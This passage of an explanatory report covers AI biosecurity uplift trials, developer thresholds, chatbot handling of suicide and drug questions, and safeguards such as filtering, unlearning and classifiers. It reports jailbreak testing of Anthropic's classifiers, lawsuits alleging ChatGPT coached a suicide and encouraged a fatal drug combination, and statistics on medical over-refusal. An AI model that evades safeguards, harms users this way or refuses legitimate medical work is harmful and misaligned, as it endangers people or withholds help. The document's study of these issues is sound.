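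Even so, the result counts against predictions of a larger benefit. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, helped lead the trial. METR (2026) reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also describes a positive trend that fell short of statistical significance. Both readings are reasonable, since a tenfold benefit from mid-2025 models on ordinary laboratory tasks now looks very unlikely, but a 1.4-fold or even twofold benefit does not.

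### Why the results disagree

Models made novices several times more accurate on computer-based tasks but had little measurable effect on how many finished the laboratory work. The obvious explanation is that text can't teach manual skills, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video can show what a careful movement or a dish of healthy cells looks like.

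Novices did unexpectedly well at growing cells, a skill people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. More than half managed it without a model or a teacher. They did much worse at DNA assembly, although part of the difficulty was choosing the right pieces, which people can do on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues examined that choice. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting correct materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, so about four in five seemed to have failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of those, or 41%, succeeded.

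The hands-on part was therefore probably easier than the original figures suggested, and bad advice accounted for more of the failures. But the 41% may be too optimistic, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful in general, and some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. SecureBio, which took part in the reanalysis, had also argued publicly that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, which is a reason for another group to repeat the reanalysis.

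Zhang's novices had done very well at designing DNA with models of the same generation, but they could program, and the researchers gave each of them a defined problem. People in the laboratory trial had to notice a problem themselves, describe it to a model and supply the right data. People in the Oxford trial had much the same difficulty with the doctors' scenarios. Two in five people in the laboratory trial's model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Still, people who used the models more did not do detectably better at growing cells.

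Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from such different studies, and want researchers to measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. They also expect a model to help people with some university biology more than complete novices, because people with that background can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. A trial limited to novices could therefore miss the people a model helps most. No laboratory trial on the scale of Hong's has tested people with some university biology.

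The laboratory trial was also easier than a real attempt in some respects and harder in others. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, work in secret or combine the separate tasks into a single project. But the rules gave them only eight weeks and barred them from studying at home or asking other people for help, restrictions that a determined person might not face. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

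Finally, models have improved since those used in the trial came out. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test has risen from about 44% to about 60%, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models give more accurate advice and handle badly worded questions better. Better advice should lead to more successes, but how many more is a guess. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as yet to be done.

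### What the developers have decided

AI companies have adopted safety policies without waiting for a clear laboratory result. These policies define levels of capability that call for stronger protection, and the companies themselves decide when a model has reached one.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The planning trials contributed to its judgement that it could no longer rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. A company that adds protection whenever it can't rule out uplift will add it whenever its evidence is poor, which is prudent if the protection has few drawbacks.

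The company has since separated two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain them.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons, with the potential for far more damage than past catastrophes. A model reaches it if it could significantly help a capable, reasonably well-resourced team to create them.

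The laboratory trial with novices bears mainly on CB-1, and the exercise with doctoral-level biologists is closer to CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model might help such attackers with a known weapon, or with part of the work on a new one, without making the new one achievable. An outsider would struggle to check where Anthropic drew the line between that kind of help and CB-2.

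OpenAI's policy has a similar division. Its "High" level covers meaningful help to novices with known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" covers help to experts with highly dangerous new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a version that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It said this was a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. That month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the company's own threshold, and it also added precautions.

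These are all self-assessments. Each company chooses the tests, the participants and the amount of improvement that counts as significant, and each has a commercial interest in the answer. That interest can favour a high estimate as well as a low one, because a warning about a model's power can also advertise it. Each company still makes the decision about a threshold, although governments do some independent testing and Anthropic has given both the American and British institutes access to models before release.

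Better trials would give outsiders more evidence, but it is hard to run them fast enough to keep up with new models. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. METR proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. A company that serves a model from its own computers could tighten the safeguards if a trial found that the model gave novices dangerous help, but this isn't possible with an open-weight model. METR also thinks developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed, since good ones take months to build.

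The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for the companies whose models it tested. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum and the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio funded it. Both have a stake in the answer, but neither controlled the trial's design. METR thinks finding people who can run such a trial well is harder than finding the money. A team of four worked on this one for more than a year.

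## Whether dangerous medical instructions need the same treatment

Laboratory work is difficult, which gives some protection against biological weapons. But most medical harm requires no special skill, so someone who asks a chatbot about medicines they already take has no such protection.

A dangerous medical answer can contribute to deliberate self-harm, an accidental overdose, or unsafe self-treatment, such as stopping a prescribed drug without telling a doctor. It can also help someone poison another person, though this is much rarer. These harms are common and usually affect one person at a time, most often the person who asked. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, whereas the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. A biological attack could kill thousands of people who had no part in the conversation, though such an attack may never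 happen.

Frequent harms are also easier to measure. Researchers can count suicides before and after someone publishes instructions, restricts a product or changes how newspapers report deaths, while the expected harm from an outbreak has to be calculated from guesses.

### Deaths before and after a book of instructions

In 1991 a guide to suicide for people with terminal illnesses became a best-seller in the United States. In a 1993 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues examined suicides in New York City in the year after the book appeared. Deaths by a method the book recommended had risen substantially, but deaths by other methods and the city's overall suicide rate had not changed significantly.

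A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found that between 1990 and 1991, deaths by the same method rose 30.8%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by another recommended method rose 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change, and the researchers cautioned that they had not proved the book caused the increases.

The totals are too coarse to show whether the book changed how many people died or only how they died. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, at a time when about 30,000 Americans a year died by suicide. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance could easily have made two successive years differ by 250. The totals are therefore compatible with the book causing no additional deaths and with it causing more than 200. The two increases do suggest that some readers followed the instructions. This matters because people survive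 some methods more often than others, so instructions can make an attempt fatal that someone would otherwise have survived.

Overall suicide rates have often risen when a new method became very common. Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011), in *Suicide epidemics*, studied men and women separately in two such episodes in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Overall rates rose in five of the six groups, by between 23% and 71%. The exception was women in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992, whose overall rate fell by 46%. Taiwan's rates had started rising in 1992, seven years before the new method spread, so the method may not explain the increase there. In a comparison of trends in East and Southeast Asia, the spread of the same method accompanied a higher overall rate in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but men in Japan seemed to switch from other methods, and there was no sign of a connection in Singapore.

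Neither study isolates the effect of information, since a method can also spread because the means become easier to get. In *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?*, Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017) looked for a more direct link in Germany. Deaths from one group of methods rose from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015, and were higher in years when more people searched Google for a related term. But searches for "depression" correlated with the deaths about as strongly, and in most age groups searches for suicide methods in general were lower when deaths were higher. With only nine yearly figures, any two things that are both rising will look strongly related. Paul and colleagues say their data can't support a causal claim.

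### Restricting means and reporting with care

The evidence for restricting physical means of suicide is better. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies. Barriers greatly reduced deaths at the sites that had them, and bans on certain highly toxic products lowered suicide rates. Smaller packs of one common medicine reduced hospital admissions, but their effect on deaths was mixed. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and many of the barrier reviews relied on the same few sites.

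The studies show little sign that people switch to another method. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that restrictions at particular sites reduced deaths by the same method by 23% and did not detectably increase deaths by other methods. The estimate for all suicides was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* describes a similar pattern in 62 evaluations of policies that restricted one class of means. The median change was 1.18 fewer deaths per 100,000 people by those means, but only 0.09 fewer overall. As with the book, there is a clear effect on one method but not on total suicides.

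These results are the best argument for making dangerous medical information harder to get. A suicidal crisis may pass, so an obstacle that only delays someone can still save their life. But declining to answer a question does not block access to the means of suicide the way a barrier or a ban does. The person can search elsewhere within seconds and may find a page that doesn't encourage them to seek help.

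Journalists have faced a similar problem for longer than AI companies. A review of 20 studies in the *British Medical Journal*, summarised in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found that suicides rose by 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Researchers call this increase the Werther effect, and they call a decrease in suicides after media reports the Papageno effect. *Is the narrative the message?*, a 2022 study, found that suicides declined after reports about people who had coped with a crisis.

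International guidelines from the WHO and a suicide-prevention association advise journalists to tell readers where to find help and to leave out the method of suicide. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of such guidelines from 11 countries. After the guidelines appeared, news items were about a third more likely to omit the method. Only three of the studies measured suicides, and their combined result was a 3% fall that could easily be due to chance. The largest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

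The guidelines are a sensible model for what a chatbot should include and leave out, but the 30% figure does not predict the effect of a chatbot's answer. A newspaper puts the method in front of thousands of readers who didn't ask for it, while a chatbot gives it to one person who did, and who is more likely to be at risk than the average newspaper reader. The chatbot can also ask that person a question and respond to the answer.

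### How chatbots answer questions about suicide

In August 2025 Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues published a study of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about suicide. Clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels by the risk a direct answer might pose. A question about which American state has the highest suicide rate counted as low-risk. The researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. 404 Media reports that they ran the tests in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers reached the models through cloud services, so they did not test the consumer apps that most people use.

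The chatbots did well at the extremes. None directly answered any very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But HealthDay reports that they did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between, and the odds of a direct answer to a high-risk question were not statistically different from those for a very-low-risk one. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were about one-eleventh of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had a 50% chance of answering a question directly, Claude's chance would be about 67% and Gemini's about 8%.

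The study measured only whether the chatbots answered, and a direct answer is not necessarily harmful. Gemini's caution could protect someone in crisis, but it could also keep a worried parent from learning something useful. *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes McBain and colleagues' conclusion that the models need "further refinement".

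*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review, found that in four studies comparing chatbots with clinicians, the chatbots were adequate at the extremes of risk but failed in the middle, and they both overrated and underrated risk. In one study, chatbots underrated the most urgent cases among veterans and overrated the least urgent, and GPT-4o recommended sending every veteran to hospital. Treating everyone as an emergency is also unsafe, because people who expect that response may stop mentioning how they feel.

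Most of these results concern models that companies have since replaced. *Beyond Simulations*, published in January 2026, compared three GPT models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, using 12,000 answers to McBain's 30 questions. It also examined 20,000 real conversations, which is useful because people in distress rarely ask a single, well-phrased question.

Newer tests therefore use whole conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, published in June 2026, clinicians independently rated the safety of simulated conversations using a common set of criteria. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually accept 0.70. This suggests that experts can agree on what a safe reply looks like. Developers need that agreement to train chatbots to reply safely.

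*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models, including some of the latest, on 610 conversations about mental health. The average score was 0.52, where 1 means meeting every criterion. Refusals explain very little of the shortfall, because only two of the models refused anything. Incomplete or mistaken answers were a much bigger problem.

### What the lawsuits allege

On the day McBain's study appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning and taking his own life, according to AP's *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025).

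In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, also sued OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) describes their complaint. They say ChatGPT at first refused to advise their son on drug use, but began telling him about doses and interactions after the launch of GPT-4o in 2024. They also allege that it stored details of his drug use, recommended which drug to take next, and encouraged the combination that killed him.

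OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said the conversations had taken place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It therefore doesn't dispute that they happened, but it does dispute that it is responsible for his death. The logs may help both sides. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*, ChatGPT noted that Nelson had a major substance-abuse problem and still advised him on how to improve his drug experiences. Other logs reportedly show it encouraging him to seek help. In the crucial exchange, it warned him against adding another substance, although the complaint says it did not mention the risk of death.

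A third case, from October 2026, concerns Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died earlier that year. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the claim that stopping the medicine contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*.

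The complaints in the Nelson and Wan cases describe software that applied medical facts to one person's situation, sounded like a doctor, and encouraged a bad decision. Even if every allegation is true, the cases are not mainly about access to dangerous facts, since leaflets and websites warn about drug interactions and about stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly. A filter that looked only for hazardous facts could miss this kind of advice, because a sentence that is harmless in a textbook may be terrible advice for a particular patient.

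Nelson's parents have asked the court to make ChatGPT shut down discussions of illegal drugs, according to Android Authority. This would prevent the kind of advice they describe, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone who has already taken a drug which symptoms require an ambulance.

### Who else asks the same questions

Poison centre doctors, toxicologists and emergency doctors need facts that could also help someone cause harm. Pharmacists routinely check combinations of medicines. A palliative nurse may have to relieve severe pain in someone who already takes several sedating drugs, and a carer at home may need to know whether an accidental second dose is serious. Harm-reduction workers, who try to make drug use less dangerous for people who are not going to stop, ask about the same combinations as the people they help.

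Patients need this information too. *Methods of Suicide Used by People With Cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that restricting cancer or psychiatric medicines could increase pain, anxiety and depression and reduce people's control over their lives, which might raise the risk of suicide. The warning is about the drugs, but it also applies to information about them. A cancer patient who can't get a clear answer about pain relief may take too little or guess at the dose.

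Refusing can also be harmful in itself. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied how users and mental-health professionals experience refusals, and recommends designing them so they don't add to distress or cut off a route to care. For someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, a standard refusal may feel like another rejection, so the rest of the conversation matters as much as the refusal.

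Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that chatbots rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44%, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash none. Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so it was more likely to refuse people who have fewer medical sources in their own language.

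A low refusal rate can still affect many people. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If ChatGPT refused to answer 0.06% of them, that would be 24,000 people a day. The real figure could be higher or lower, because people's questions differ from those in a benchmark.

Average refusal rates also don't show who gets refused. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Claude Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 conversations (1.6%), but the refusals were concentrated among questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients. Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5% of the same set, but it refused between 8.0% and 99.4% on five of the eight biomedical benchmarks in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). A single rate of medical over-refusal therefore means little unless we know what people asked.

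Refusals are more common when a model controls something physical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a health-care robot, and on average they refused 11.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, and one small open model refused 57%. The safest models did not generally refuse harmless instructions more often than the others, so safety does not seem to require this much refusal, although some caution makes sense for a machine that can injure a patient.

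Some models refuse too rarely. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with false medical evidence and found no refusals in the 1,600 answers checked, even where following the evidence could be hazardous. The models often treated the evidence as true. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian mental-health ethics, found that models that refused more often tended to score lower on ethics. Some of these were specialised models whose answers had become worse in general, so refusing may not have caused the low scores. Still, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe for patients.

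None of these tests directly measures how often a toxicologist, a carer and a person in crisis each get a suitable answer to the same question. *MedRiskEval* (2025) comes closer because it considers medical risk from the user's point of view and includes questions written as a patient would ask them. But a language model wrote those questions, and real patients are likely to be vaguer.

### Three ways to respond

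A provider can withhold the dangerous detail from everyone, answer with support, or give fuller answers to people whose professional role it has verified. Answering with support means explaining the danger and what to do about it, asking whether the person is safe, and offering a route to help, while leaving out anything that would help someone choose or carry out a method. The responses address different harms:

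| Response | Self-harm | Accidental overdose and unsafe self-treatment | Poisoning someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Helps if the delay lets a crisis pass | Helps little, and may remove a warning | Helps if the poisoner doesn't look elsewhere |
| Answering with support | Helps if the chatbot recognises the risk | Helps most | Helps only by leaving out details |
| Answering by verified role | Depends on what everyone else receives | Depends on what everyone else receives | Helps if the poisoner can't pass the check |

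Withholding works best for detail that almost nobody needs for medical care, such as a comparison of ways to die, and works badly for questions about safety. Someone who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together may take them even if the chatbot refuses to answer, without learning that the combination is dangerous.

Answering with support suits most of the people who ask, including carers and patients. In an emergency, people usually need to know which symptoms are dangerous and whom to call, and a chatbot can tell them this without explaining how to cause the emergency. However, this approach relies on the chatbot recognising less obvious signs of risk, which the chatbots in McBain's study did poorly. The chatbot must also keep doing this through a long conversation, and the Nelson complaint describes advice that changed over time. The research on media reports of coping makes this approach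 plausible, but none of these studies compared outcomes for people who received support with outcomes for people who received a refusal.

Verifying someone's role helps toxicologists and pharmacists, whose work requires details that a supportive answer leaves out, but it doesn't help a daughter looking after her father or a harm-reduction volunteer with no licence to show. Doctors can also be suicidal, and a licence doesn't show whether they are. AI systems should therefore offer support even to verified users when the conversation suggests they are at risk.

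Withholding instructions from the public, with access for verified specialists, is easier to justify when they could help cause an outbreak. Few members of the public need such instructions, and offering the user support would do little for the potential victims. A company that applied the medical rule to biological weapons would be relying on a conversation to dissuade someone with strong reasons to lie. Restricting medical instructions to specialists, however, would turn away many patients and carers to stop a few people who might look elsewhere.

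A few substances fall under both rules. Doctors use botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, and the US government also lists it as a select agent. A patient's question about side effects should get a normal medical answer, while a question about producing the toxin should be handled as restricted biology. Blocking every question that names the toxin would block the patient's too, so a company has to distinguish between the two kinds of request.

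## Whether the dangerous part can be separated from the useful part

A company may want its model to answer a patient's question about botulinum toxin but not a question about producing it, so it needs a reliable way to tell the two apart. Somebody must first decide which knowledge is dangerous, and software must then apply that decision to text it has never seen. Developers can leave dangerous documents out of the training data, or try to erase the knowledge after training. They can also keep the knowledge in the model but restrict access to it, or check requests and answers. Each method catches some of the dangerous material but also loses or blocks some useful material.

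### Leaving documents out

A model can't state a fact that it never learned and can't work out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with most of the dual-use biology removed.

Their full filter has two steps. Software first searches each document for terms from a list that another language model drew up from about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which is more than 90% of them. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, some of them labelled by experts, then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

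The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase that used more specialised text. Using the classifier in the final phase lowered that share to 4.96%, keeping nearly half of the documents the word list alone would have removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and even their gentler filter removed far more than the small dangerous part that biosecurity researchers usually describe.

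The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and in one format they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. They also tested high-school and college biology, but left out virology because it overlapped too much with the restricted material. A filter would be most likely to remove something useful in virology, but we can't tell from this study whether a filtered model could still teach a virology student.

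Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them and other safeguards usually disappear within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms, but they think an attacker would find it harder to assemble good training text, since a fairly harmless research collection of this kind cost more than $200,000 to make.

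The protection fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the abstract that contained its answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. A model connected to a search engine could find such a passage by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. This reply is not fully convincing, because helping people find and combine published facts is one of the main ways a model might make them more dangerous.

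The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed material in a separate database, which the model could access only when a trusted user asks.

Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were much less capable than the leading systems. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data. Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general habits. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. Filtering would therefore probably do little to stop a chatbot from encouraging someone's drug use.

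### Trying to erase what a model has learned

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from an existing one, which is called unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gave them a shared test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous facts, experts wrote questions about related or preliminary knowledge, and the benchmark's developers removed anything sensitive or under export control. A successful method lowers a model's score on these questions but not on general tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

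One well-known method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged when it reads a collection of ordinary text, and pushes that activity in an unrelated direction when it reads a collection of hazardous text, so that it can no longer process the hazardous material normally. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well as long as nobody tampered with the models. Circuit breaking had the advantage of also stopping the model from using a hazardous passage that someone had supplied.

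But the knowledge that circuit breaking had seemed to erase returned quickly when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further, even on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Companies often retrain open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally undo the safeguard. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of tampering than either did alone, though no combination resisted every attack.

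Scores on the benchmark can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to set aside many questions that models could answer without reading them.

A model that gets the questions wrong may still give dangerous help. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) removed the answer options and had models reply in their own words. After one common form of unlearning, a model answered 8.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, but at least one of three AI judges found usable detail in 13.8% of its replies, compared with 45.0% before unlearning. On questions whose correct answer was itself usable, the share was 38.7%. The model rarely refused. It mostly gave wrong answers, some of which included correct details.

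### Keeping the knowledge under lock

Lee and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER think that erasing knowledge is a mistake. Their method, Token Inoculation, leaves it in the model but ties it to a special marker that only the provider can insert. They first score each sentence in a collection of hazardous documents and put the marker in front of those that score above a threshold. They train the model on this text, then train it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse the same questions when it is absent. The provider leaves the marker out when it serves the public, so the model refuses, and users can't unlock the answers by typing the marker themselves.

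On the largest model they used for most of their tests, this cut the score on the benchmark's hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%. The average on three groups of MMLU questions (biology, virology and non-scientific subjects) fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse, without also training it to answer, cut the hazardous score to 1.9% but also cut the MMLU average to 47.9%. Testing only hazardous questions can therefore make a method look safer when it also blocks many harmless answers.

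The improvement was smaller when the model had to write its own answers. It refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, none of which the original model had refused. Training only to refuse raised the refusal rate on ordinary virology to 48.2%. To find out why the model refused ordinary questions, Lee and colleagues mapped how it represented each question. They found that 43% of the virology questions lay in the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The model could evidently tell many of these apart, but a simple boundary between the two groups would still misclassify many ordinary virology questions.

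They also tested whether more knowledge makes a model refuse more accurately, by varying the share of correct answers in the practice material from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 models). If this holds for larger models, keeping the dangerous material in a model may help it recognise that material, but would also leave more to reveal if the safeguard fails.

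The lock doesn't protect a model whose files an attacker has, so Lee and colleagues recommend it only for models that stay on a provider's computers. Their hazard score is crude because it relies on how closely a sentence resembles lists of keywords. Even so, at the threshold that worked best for multiple-choice questions, it flagged only 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous documents, which suggests that discarding whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, also discards many harmless sentences.

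The least-privilege approach that Rauba and colleagues proposed would lock knowledge by limiting the calculations a model can do for each request. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying by large grids of numbers. Their method approximates a grid *W* as a sum of simpler pieces in a fixed order:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_*g*_*a*_*g*_

Each *b* is a column of numbers, each *a* is a row, and *g* is the number of pieces the provider switches on. A low *g* leaves the model with fewer possible calculations, and the highest *g* restores its full ability. Further training keeps the model usable at lower values of *g*.

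Rauba and colleagues found settings for a model with half a billion parameters that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little loss in other subjects. Suppressing a whole subject is much easier than separating vaccine research from weapons research within virology. A provider would also need a way to choose the right setting for each request, which would again require telling dangerous requests from useful ones. Rauba and colleagues warn that users might recover suppressed abilities, and that a provider could use the method for hidden censorship or discriminatory levels of access.

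### Classifiers that follow written rules

Large providers can leave the model unchanged and check its requests and responses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. Staff write a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medicines and high-school chemistry. A language model writes thousands of example questions and answers for each entry, and software translates and rewords them to add variety. Two classifiers learn from these examples. One checks each request, and the other checks the response as the model writes it and can stop the response partway through.

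The written rules are easy to change when a new danger appears, and people can read them to see what the classifiers should block. Sharma and colleagues say that listing the permitted subjects is essential, because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples is more likely to block harmless requests on similar subjects.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test an early version of its classifiers by looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on nearly every restricted question. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, for prizes of up to $15,000. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased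 refusals on Anthropic's public chatbot by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's classifiers. Some testers had got past the earlier classifiers by disguising their requests or the model's answers, so the new system evaluates each answer together with the question. It also has two stages. The first uses very little compute to measure the model's internal activity during every conversation, and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The final decision combines the scores from both stages, which is more accurate than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

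In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the first paper, but they also report 0.073% for their own version of the old design. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design, perhaps better training or a different threshold. The saving in computing power is clearer, since the new system needs about 3.5% as much as the old one.

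Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness, but it didn't work on every one of the eight test questions. This doesn't prove no universal jailbreak exists. Testers in the prize programme had also failed to find one for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

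The 0.05% figure is reassuring for most users, but it covers every kind of conversation, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of conversations concern biology and all the flags fall among them, the system would refuse 5% of biology conversations, and the rate for virologists could be much higher. The average also combines correct refusals with mistaken ones. The refusals by Claude Fable 5's filters on several biomedical tests suggest that a system can have a low overall rate and still badly obstruct one profession.

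### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the requests it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests about biology, 10 of them from people who intend harm, and its classifier flags 99% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 10 malicious requests (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about 10,000 innocent ones (9,999,990 × 0.001), so only about one flagged request in 1,000 is malicious.

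The share of real alarms depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

| Innocent requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

Catching the last 1% of malicious requests would hardly change these figures. For half of the flagged requests to be malicious, the classifier could wrongly flag only one innocent request in a million. No developer has shown an error rate close to that on biology questions.

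This matters most if an alarm has serious consequences. A provider that closed an account or called the police after every alarm would wrong about 1,000 people for each one it rightly caught. Staff who spent five minutes on each of 10,000 alarms would need more than 800 hours. Refusing one request does much less harm, and 10,000 refusals among 10 million requests is one in 1,000. Some of those refusals will be minor annoyances, though others will stop a day's work.

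A second classifier can help. If the first raised 1,000 false alarms for every real one, a second that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones would leave 10 false alarms for every real one. But the second may make the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging a vaccine question because it names a dangerous virus. The two stages in Anthropic's system make partly different mistakes, but those mistakes are not independent.

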